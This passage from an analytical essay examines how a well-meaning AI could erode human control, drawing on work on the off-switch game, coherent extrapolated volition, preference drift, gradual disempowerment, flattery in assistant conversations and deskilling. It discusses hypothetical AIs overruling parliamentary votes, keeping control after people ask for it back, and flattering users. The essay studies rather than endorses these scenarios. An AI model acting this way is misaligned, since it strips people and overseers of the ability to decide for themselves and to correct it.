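These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. When the model left out something she cared about, the robot obeyed her less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more. Because real models of people are almost certain to be wrong somewhere, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

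A model of human welfare could easily leave out the value of having a say. An AI that counted only health and money would see parliament's vote to reopen a rural hospital as a mistake, along with any later vote to let humans keep making the decisions. An AGI would presumably know that people care about democracy, so it would be more likely to give their say too little weight than none. But it would still err toward overruling people's votes, including those that could correct its error.

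### Lives lost while people deliberate

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If faster decisions by an AI could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a 90-day consultation would result in 153,000 preventable deaths. A benevolent AI therefore has a reason to hurry that an indifferent one lacks.

This reason is weaker than the number makes it seem, because many life-saving measures would not need a long consultation. People would quickly approve a safe cure for malaria, for example. Urgency conflicts with deliberation only when a life-saving measure is contested, as a ban on private cars or the closure of small hospitals would be. Under ordinary morality, it can also be right to respect people's decisions even when some die as a result. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without waiting for consent, but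 they don't force treatment on a competent adult who refuses it, even if she will die. An AI that shared those values would not force a life-saving measure on people who were able to decide and had refused it.

Bostrom's paper shows how far concern for existing people can push towards speed. He compares the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

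(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. In Bostrom's fuller models, researchers can use a delay to reduce the risk, and he assumes they make their fastest progress just after AGI becomes available, when they can study the real system. The best pause at that point often lasts months or a few years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The statistician Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom asks readers, in his preface to the online version, not to fixate on the numbers, and warns that the analysis omits other important factors.

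The main benefit of waiting in these models is a lower risk of catastrophe, and they give no weight to people's say, either for or against waiting. This omission matters because an AI that was sure of its own good intentions would put the risk near zero, and at low risk the models generally recommend launching as soon as possible. The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses when to have her operation, but a single launch date applies to everyone. Bostrom observes that old and ill people would do best with an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait.

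An AI that also counted people who do not yet exist might be far more patient. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second's delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes at least ten trillion potential human lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds. He still argued against haste, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the total, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a century of deliberation would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in ten million.

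Two benevolent AIs could agree on all the facts and still wait for very different lengths of time, depending on whose lives they counted. The one that waited longer would be doing so for safety, though, so it might stop consulting people once it was satisfied that the future was secure.

### Could the AI predict what people would decide?

An AI might try to avoid the conflict between speed and consent by predicting what people would decide and doing it straight away. If it could forecast a parliamentary vote almost perfectly, it would learn almost nothing new from the vote, so in the off-switch game it would have no reason to wait.

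Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a more ambitious kind of prediction as the goal of a friendly AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He decides on box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was and wanted to help him would give him box B.

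Yudkowsky extended this to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", as *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him. It would act on those wishes where they converged. This would correct people's errors without imposing the AI's own values. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky denied that the collective volition would be something external that a separate AI tried to satisfy. If the system worked, people who switched it on would be putting humanity's own better-informed will into effect, which could include rewriting the AI or replacing it with something else. On this view, people would keep their say because their considered wishes would determine what happened.

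The opposing view is that deciding is part of what makes a decision ours. Suppose a country used a perfect opinion poll to install the winner of an election without holding it. Voters would get the same government without having chosen it. No candidate would have had to answer their questions, and nobody would have changed her mind after an argument with a neighbour. The losing side would also have less reason to accept the result. This view applies more to some decisions than to others. Fred wants the diamond and doesn't care about choosing a box, but he would probably care about choosing his wife, even if an AI could predict whom he would marry.

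Sometimes there may also be no definite outcome to predict. When a family argues about whether a grandmother should move into a care home, the outcome may depend on who speaks first and what the others discover about their own feelings. An AI might correctly forecast a 60% chance that she moves. If it then arranged the move, it would be making the decision itself, because the family had not yet made one.

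The problem grows as the AI imagines people who know more and more. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who hopes for good hunting and wants to become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random grid of simulated cells will eventually go blank. If the hunter-gatherer would come to share that interest after enough education, an AI that satisfied it now would be serving a person he hasn't become and might not choose to become.

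A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can reply that a good extrapolation would take account of people's wish to decide for themselves, so the AI might conclude that it should leave many decisions to them. That may well be correct, and it would meet the opening objection. But people would then keep their say only because the AI had predicted that they wanted it. If the prediction were wrong, they might have no way to overrule it.

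### Kindness across a large gap

Asking people what they want and predicting their answers both become harder when the AI has options that people cannot understand. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans succeed if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which is a stricter test than caring for them well by human standards.

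In the first memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. When a disease kills the colonies, they do nothing, because fighting disease is not a task the ants could have given them. In later memoirs, the humans may study science but may use it only in limited ways. Some may only give information, and they cannot explain an infectious fungus to an ant. Others may take only actions that an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

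Humans with more freedom have different problems. In the sixth memoir, they treat the ant hill as sacred and spread through the galaxy to defend it. The ants stay safe on Earth and don't know what a planet is, though they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides the ants would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and they gave up asking the ants long ago.

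The Council is attempting something close to Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such options would have to be very different from real ants. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mainly on a human idea of what is good for ants.

If an ant vetoed an antifungal, humans would learn nothing from the veto about whether the antifungal was good for the ant. In the same way, an AI far enough ahead of people would learn nothing from their vetoes on matters they could not understand. Asking people is worthwhile in the off-switch game because their answers give the AI information. Without that information, the AI would have a reason to ask only if it valued people's say for its own sake.

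Conitzer allows that the gap may be smaller than this. If nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, people might still contribute usefully to decisions, given enough effort and help from AI. He is not confident of that, and points out that physicists have gained little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics in a century. But people can often judge a proposal without understanding how it works. Voters take positions on nuclear power without knowing nuclear physics, because someone can tell them about the costs, the risks and the waste. An AGI that redesigned a health service could explain most of what mattered in similar terms, including which towns would lose their hospitals.

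The analogy with ants is more worrying if a superintelligence's best options had consequences that nobody could explain to people. The superintelligence could still limit itself to options it could explain, like the humans who lead infected ants away by hand. People would then keep their say but have to forgo whatever help was their equivalent of the antifungal.

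## How can many small, helpful decisions add up to a loss of control?

Even a benevolent AI might settle many smaller matters without asking people, and the five-step argument depends on those decisions adding up to a loss of control. Researchers have described two ways this could happen. An AI's advice could gradually change what people want, or institutions that used to need people could stop needing them.

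### When advice changes what people want

Mitelut and colleagues argue that people's intentions, which most alignment work takes as given, have causes. Upbringing, culture and politics all shape what people want, and an AI that advises them every day will shape it too. The AI then learns what they now want and serves that. By the standard of intent alignment, this isn't a failure, because the AI is doing what the person wants at every moment.

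Suppose the health service's AI advises patients on where to have a routine operation. It usually recommends the large city hospital, where results are slightly better, over a smaller one. Patients go there, get used to it and tell their neighbours. A survey the next year shows a stronger preference for the city hospital, so the AI recommends it more often. Eventually the small hospital loses its surgeons and closes for lack of patients. The AI gave honest advice every time, and every patient was free to ignore it.

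Mitelut and colleagues also expect that an AI aiming to satisfy people would simplify their wants. Working out how an action will affect many people's future options takes a great deal of computation, while a person with a few predictable wants is easy to please. The AI would change people's ideas about friendship or a fair society sooner than basic wants like hunger, because those ideas are more flexible. People might not notice the change, because they can still feel in control after they have lost control.

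This pressure towards simpler wants depends on the AI's goals. An AI that seeks approval benefits when people are easy to please. A benevolent AI has no such motive, and might think it harmful to simplify what people want. It could still change people's wants by accident, since good advice is persuasive whatever the adviser's motive.

### Four options of equal value

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with simulations. In the simplest, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that give different rewards with different probabilities. Each action's average reward is 1, so the person picks at random. An AI watches 10,000 of these choices, keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and at every step ranks the one with the highest estimate first.

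| Reward | Chance of receiving it | Average value | How often the AI ranks it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

The percentages in the last column are averages over ten runs. The person is indifferent and would choose each action 25% of the time, so the AI has developed preferences that the person doesn't share.

The unevenness comes from how the AI learns. Each time the person tries an action, the AI moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. When the rare reward of 100 arrives, the estimate jumps by about 10. It then shrinks by a tenth with each failure and falls below 1 after about 22. Because the reward comes only about once in 100 tries, the estimate is below 1 roughly four-fifths of the time, and the AI seldom ranks that action best. Mitelut and colleagues explain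 the bias by saying that the AI more often ranks actions with noisier rewards best. That fits the other three actions but not this one, which has the noisiest rewards.

Designers could easily reduce this bias. An AI that averaged the whole record, instead of giving most weight to recent results, would usually make much more accurate estimates. A capable one could tell the person that the four options are equally good. Mitelut and colleagues grant that fixes exist, but stress that the simulated AI ends up biased even though it is truthful, knows the exact rewards and has no goals of its own. The bias does no harm at this stage, because the AI only watches.

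### A small push in one direction

The next simulation has no AI, and the person's values drift at random, as they might through ordinary life. The four actions again have the same average reward. After 10,000 steps the person still chooses all four about equally often, although the value of one action has drifted further than the rest in the run that Mitelut and colleagues show.

They then add an AI that recommends whichever action it thinks the person values most. Each recommendation raises the value of that action by 1/200 of the size of the random drift. Over the run, one action comes to provide practically all the person's reward. The person also receives more total reward than without the AI, so a satisfaction survey would record an improvement.

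A simple calculation shows how such a small push can matter. Suppose that random drift moves an option's value up or down by 1 at each step. Most of these movements cancel out, whereas a push that always goes the same way does not. After n steps,

typical distance drifted ≈ √n

total push = n ÷ 200

After 10,000 steps, the drift has typically moved the value by about 100 and the push has moved it by 50. So a push that is 0.5% as large as the drift at each step ends up half as large in total, and after 40,000 steps the two are equal. The simulated AI also tends to push toward whichever option is already ahead, so it amplifies any lead the drift created by chance.

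Small decisions add up to a loss of control only if they push in the same direction. If an AI's decisions sometimes gave people more responsibility and sometimes less, their effects would largely cancel out. But a health-service AI's decisions would consistently push in one direction if it always chose the more efficient arrangement, or always did a job itself when it could do it better than an official.

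Mitelut and colleagues say that biases from random drift can correct themselves. That isn't true of purely random drift, because √n also grows without limit. Some options could eventually fall far behind even with no AI involved, though it would take much longer.

They also tried an AI that sees only the person's starting values, an idea that other researchers had proposed for content recommenders that polarise their users. This partly protected the person's range of choices but didn't stop it from narrowing. In real life, an adviser that still served the wishes a woman had at 20 would also be little use to her at 50. Mitelut and colleagues prefer a hard limit on how far an AI may shift any value.

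### What the simulations assume

Mitelut and colleagues assume that recommending an option to someone makes them value it more. Their simulation shows what this feedback would do, but isn't evidence that the feedback exists. People sometimes dislike being told what to do. If that made them value a recommended option less, their choices might stay varied.

Jakesch and co-authors (2023), cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their finished texts. This doesn't necessarily mean that what those people want has changed in a lasting way.

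The model also treats every influence except the AI's as random. Parents, advertisers and churches each push steadily in one direction too, and some of them would push against the AI. A person with several strong influences would be harder to steer than the simulated one.

Another assumption is that having agency means continuing to want a variety of options. At the end of the simulation, all four actions are still available, but the person has stopped wanting three of them. That need not be a loss of agency. A man who has tried every restaurant in town and now always goes to the same one has as much agency as before. The simulated case looks worse because no option was better than the others at the start, so chance and the AI's recommendations determined which one the person came to prefer. Yet both people might describe their experience in the same way, so even a benevolent AI could find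 it hard to tell whether it had helped someone discover a preference or had created one.

The hospital patients lose more than the simulated person does. Once the small hospital has closed, a patient who changes her mind can't go back to it, and people who never followed the AI's advice can't use it either.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a whole society could lose its say without any AI seeking power. They argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

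Firms make what people want because people earn money and spend it. For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks, but an AGI could do nearly all the intellectual ones. Most income would then no longer go to workers, and AI systems would make more of the decisions about hiring and investment. The change could begin before AI was able to do the work. If students expect AI to do the accounts, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will need the AI more.

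Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful it could become. That limit weakens if AI systems also create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in some models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

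Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If AI generated the revenue and did the work of security forces and officials, elections could continue, but citizens would lose their other ways to pressure the government.

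Losses of control in one area can spread to another, even when people try to prevent it. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes its profits to pay everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that restricted AI-made content to protect human culture would gain power over what its citizens read. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry spent its own profits for decades.

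The weakest part of this account is the claim that influence depends heavily on being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that voting rights can survive for a long time without economic leverage. But retired people live among workers who expect to grow old, and human officials run Norway, so neither example shows how a society would fare if hardly anyone were needed.

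### Which steps need competition?

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about a world of competing firms and states. A single benevolent AI with no rivals would remove only some of the pressures they describe.

| Change | Main pressure behind it | With one benevolent AI and no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hand over decisions | Rivals that do so gain customers | Less pressure, though the AI may still decide better |
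| States automate defence | Fear of falling behind other states | Disappears |
| AI companies lobby against limits | Profit | Disappears |
| Officials leave drafting and planning to AI | Speed, cost and consistency | Remains |
| People stop learning certain skills | They expect AI to do the work | Remains |
| People turn to AI for advice and company | It is patient and always available | Remains |
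| The state no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers | AI supplies revenue and security | Remains, but the AI has its own reasons to serve people |

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment. In the worse kind, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A benevolent AI would prevent that. The changes that remain are mostly ones that people would choose because each makes life easier. They lead to relative disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have less and less influence.

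The last row of the table matters most for a benevolent AI. Today, being needed protects people from institutions that don't care about them. If the AI cares about people, they can lose this protection and still be treated well. But they would then have little to bargain with if the AI's goals turned out to be slightly wrong, or if they disagreed with it.

A lone AI could leave accountancy to human accountants and accept somewhat worse accounts without losing anything to a rival. This might be harder for many benevolent AIs that each serve a different client. They could all see that people were losing influence overall, but any AI that left work to people would put its own client at a disadvantage. They might solve the problem by agreeing to leave some work to people, and they could probably negotiate faster than governments do. Their clients would still have to accept the agreement, unless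 the AIs imposed it on them.

### Would people let it happen?

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Krook expects human autonomy to decline slowly and irreversibly until society reaches a tipping point and people lose control to AI systems. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that this forecast treats people as passive throughout. He makes a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they include only feedback that worsens the loss of control and neglect resistance that could slow or reverse it.

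Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, rose against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection against AI. Jedlička thinks future protests could be stronger because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He adds that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. He calls such a social break a "social singularity".

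Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect people to have trouble coordinating because economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, and they think an AI-run security force might stop unrest before it grew. A benevolent AI would presumably not suppress peaceful protest, so the second answer doesn't apply to it.

But a benevolent AI would also give people less to protest about. Jedlička expects hostile movements to form among those who lose jobs, status or autonomy, especially if governments do nothing to compensate them. A benevolent AI would make sure nobody went hungry and try to find everyone a respected role, so the remaining opponents would be people who objected to the loss of autonomy itself. Such people can be determined, and independence movements have often accepted poverty in exchange for self-government. Those movements were usually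 fighting foreign rulers, though, and it is harder to organise against helpful advice that most people have asked for.

Jedlička also admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His case for divergence between countries is stronger. The European Union, the United States and China regulate AI very differently, so people may lose influence quickly in one place and slowly in another. A permanent worldwide loss would require the same outcome in all of them. If even one large country kept human officials in charge, others could see the benefits and drawbacks.

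However, Jedlička's own discussion of lock-in supports the idea that small decisions add up. Early choices can become hard to change because so much else comes to depend on them, even when the alternatives were no worse. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. An early decision to write a ministry's records in a form only AI can easily read might last for similar reasons.

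### How much do people hand over now?

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, list their affiliation as Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each relevant conversation, and over 95% of its ratings in a validation test were within one severity level of a human's. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

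| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare. When they involve actions, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Some users asked the AI what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

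The moderate cases, in which a user regularly hands over significant but separate decisions, are more relevant to a gradual loss of control. They are also more common than moderate distortion of beliefs or values. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their study can't show whether such decisions add up. To test the mechanism in Mitelut's simulations, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and see whether their wants narrowed. The study's definition also differs from a loss of human relevance. If an AGI understood a woman's values perfectly and ran her life by them, her actions would fit her values even though she decided almost nothing.

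Some of the harm also came from faults that a benevolent AI wouldn't have. The assistant distorted beliefs most often through flattery, agreeing with what the user already suspected. Delegation could persist even with a benevolent AI, because people have more reason to hand over decisions to a better adviser. Anthropic notes that users generally asked the AI to decide or write for them, rather than being passive victims of manipulation.

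Sharma and colleagues also examined trends in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what users discussed can't fully explain the increase. Different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The researchers could not separate these causes.

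Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but not when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Training an AI on immediate approval could therefore reward it for taking over people's decisions, which is close to what Mitelut and colleagues fear.

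Sharma and colleagues tested part of this fear on a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and is used to train an assistant. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the assistant's usual answers. This suggests that training with the preference model neither strongly encourages nor strongly discourages disempowering answers. The program that graded the answers was unreliable, so the test could have missed a small effect.

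HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests how often AI assistants behave in ways that support human agency. A benchmark like this can help developers compare assistants, but it doesn't measure what happens in users' lives. An AGI could score well by encouraging people to decide for themselves, yet they might still follow its advice every time because it was nearly always right.

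## Could people take back control if they changed their minds?

People who always follow an AI's advice have not permanently lost their influence if they can stop whenever they like. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. This is much harder to show than the loss itself. A country might let an AI run its hospitals for fifty years and still be able to take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against concluding that a loss is permanent because people have not recovered by some date. Someone who finds that a country has not recovered by 2060 would also need to explain why it could not recover later before calling the loss permanent.

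### What makes a loss irreversible?

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can bring back a dead patient, or a language that died with its last speaker and left no record. Few government decisions are like this. A later parliament can change payment rules and staffing plans.

More often, people could undo a change but would have to give up too much. Suppose parliament could put human planners back in charge of the health service, but doing so would cause 2,000 extra deaths a year for ten years. Whether the loss is irreversible depends on what voters would sacrifice to get their say back, and they may disagree about that. The sacrifice required grows as more institutions come to depend on the AI's plans, and shrinks if somebody trains planners in advance.

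A change can also last because nobody wants to undo it. Almost anyone could go back to washing clothes by hand, but hardly anyone wants to, and it would be odd to call that a loss of control. But suppose decades of living with the AI have made people stop wanting to run their own affairs. They could still take control back if they tried, but they will never try. Whether they have a "realistic means" of restoring their influence then depends partly on how they lost interest.

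### Why not just ask for it back?

The main reply to the worry is that a well-meaning AI would return control if people asked for it. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, would do so because its designers built it that way, and a benevolent AI would do so because it cares about what people want. Rulers usually resist giving up power, but this AI would help people take it back. It could hand over control one region at a time. An AI that can redesign a health service in a week can presumably design one that people are able to run.

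This is a good reply, but it holds more reliably for a corrigible AI than for a benevolent one. A benevolent AI that expected the change to cause 2,000 extra deaths a year might ask parliament to reconsider, or decide that voters who understood the consequences would not want the change. It might even keep control for a while because it expected that doing so would give people more of what they valued in the long run.

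A corrigible AI would not refuse on those grounds, but its designers must decide whose requests it obeys. If 52% of voters want human planners and 48% want to keep the AI, either choice disappoints millions of people. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to a person or group, so the same situation can leave some people in control and others without it.

Even if the AI would honour any clear request from an elected parliament, people could still fail to recover control. They might lack the skill to use it, or essential services might not run without the AI. They might also no longer want to ask, or be unable to judge whether they should.

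### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. The tool was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

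Before they began using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, also below the original rate, although that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

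The AI may not have caused the drop. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani told Science Media Centre UK that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the drop (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Poland had also suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to treat people from their waiting lists, who may have differed from earlier patients. The largest drops were at the clinics with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how much they find.

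Nobody tested whether the doctors' skill returned with practice. It might, because they were still doing 47% of their examinations without AI and so are unlikely to have forgotten how. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew that the AI was not coming back.

Randomised trials give better evidence about cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. Half or slightly more of the participants could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems, while the rest had no AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

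| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could solve three by using the AI's answers. When they instead excluded people based on an unaided test, the gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

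In that second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints protects people.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterward, so Liu and colleagues can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that this and similar trials do not establish durable skill loss. The participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

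Other trials have mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a trial in which software engineers who learned a new programming tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while studying did better on a later test. AI access increased their gains from one study session by about a quarter, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Some of the initial gain might reflect students breaking the test's rules.

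None of this evidence shows that a ministry could not relearn its work. Sahoo's equation for declining capacity ruled out recovery only because it had no term for training. Suppose that a country loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, as in his worst case, but that training restores a tenth of whatever is missing. If C is capacity as a share of its original level, then

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.17) + 0.10 × (1 − C)

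Capacity now settles at about 37% instead of falling towards zero. If the country then stopped delegating, ending the 17% loss, capacity would return to 80% in about eleven years. The training rate is invented, and it would be lower if few skilled people remained to teach. A generation that grew up with the AI would also have no experience to fall back on, unlike the doctors in Poland, who had decades of it. But a benevolent AI would probably be an excellent teacher, so lost skill seems more likely to slow the return of control to people than to prevent it permanently.

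### Services that cannot stop

A slow handover requires the AI to keep working while people learn. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people who propose switching a system off assume that they can spot the danger in time, reach the parts responsible and stop them without creating a worse hazard. A country whose AI dispatches the ambulances and orders the insulin cannot assume that stopping it won't create a worse hazard. Switching off the AI also wouldn't cancel the contracts that other organisations had already signed on its advice.

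Sienicki and Sienicki want a shutdown plan to settle who can order a shutdown, how connected systems will respond and which services will continue by independent means. Human dispatchers, for example, are a poor backup if their maps, telephones and rosters all come from the AI's network.

Societies can maintain backups for decades, as hospitals do with emergency generators they hardly ever use. Human planners would be harder to keep as a backup, because they would run a health service worse than the AI, whereas a generator supplies the same electricity as the mains. To keep the planners' skills up, governments would have to either pay them for work that isn't useful or let them run some services badly. Governments looking for savings might cut the planners long before anyone needed them.

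As long as people trust the AI, it can keep services running during the handover, and their dependence on it mostly makes the process slower and more expensive. If they want control back because they have stopped trusting it, they can't safely rely on its help, and they may have to choose between keeping a system they fear and losing services they need.

### When people no longer want to ask

An AI that returns control on request protects only people who still want control. Some alignment researchers compare human values to a machine-learning system, which can work well in situations like those it was trained on but behave erratically in others. People formed their values in a world where change was fairly slow and nobody had much power. An AI that quickly gave them great power and unfamiliar choices could put them in situations where their moral judgement no longer worked.

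This could happen with no intent to manipulate anyone. While trying to learn what people most enjoy, an AI might find entertainment that they can't resist but wouldn't approve of on reflection. Or suppose a voter asks whether self-government is worth the trouble. The AI sincerely looks for the best argument and produces one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. She accepts it, repeats it to her friends and never asks for control back.

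People can partly defend themselves against persuasion by noticing when an argument's conclusion feels wrong and by discussing it with others who are not convinced. Careful reasoning has also served people well in conditions very different from those in which human brains evolved. But cults and conspiracy theories win followers with arguments made by humans, and a superintelligence would be much more persuasive.

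A benevolent AI might also have to counter other AIs that served people who wanted to change everyone else's values. Those AIs would have the easier task, because they could readily measure whether someone had changed her mind, while the benevolent AI would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information. To protect people, it might start controlling what they heard, which would further reduce their agency.

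It is also hard to say when values have become corrupted. Many people in 1700 would have thought the values of a society that let women vote were corrupt. One possible test is to ask what people would have wanted if the AI had never existed, but that becomes harder to answer as AI becomes involved in more of their lives. After a century, even an honest AI might be unable to tell whether people had been led away from wanting control or had sensibly lost interest in it.

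### When people cannot tell whether to ask

People might still want control in principle but be unable to tell whether they could use it well. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask an AI for help in the middle phase but not in the last. Anyone judging them by their performance with the AI would have overestimated how well they later did alone. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for people who had not, although those who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

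A ministry that judged its own competence by how well its hospitals were running would make a similar mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone do not find out what they are capable of, so officials might also make the opposite mistake and assume that they could not cope.

If people asked the AI whether they could take back control, it would have the best information and would answer honestly, but they would be relying on it to tell them whether they relied on it too much. They could get independent evidence by running one region's hospitals without the AI for a month each year. This would show how much worse the service became and whether the officials improved with practice, though some patients might suffer.

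### How Britain took back its trade policy

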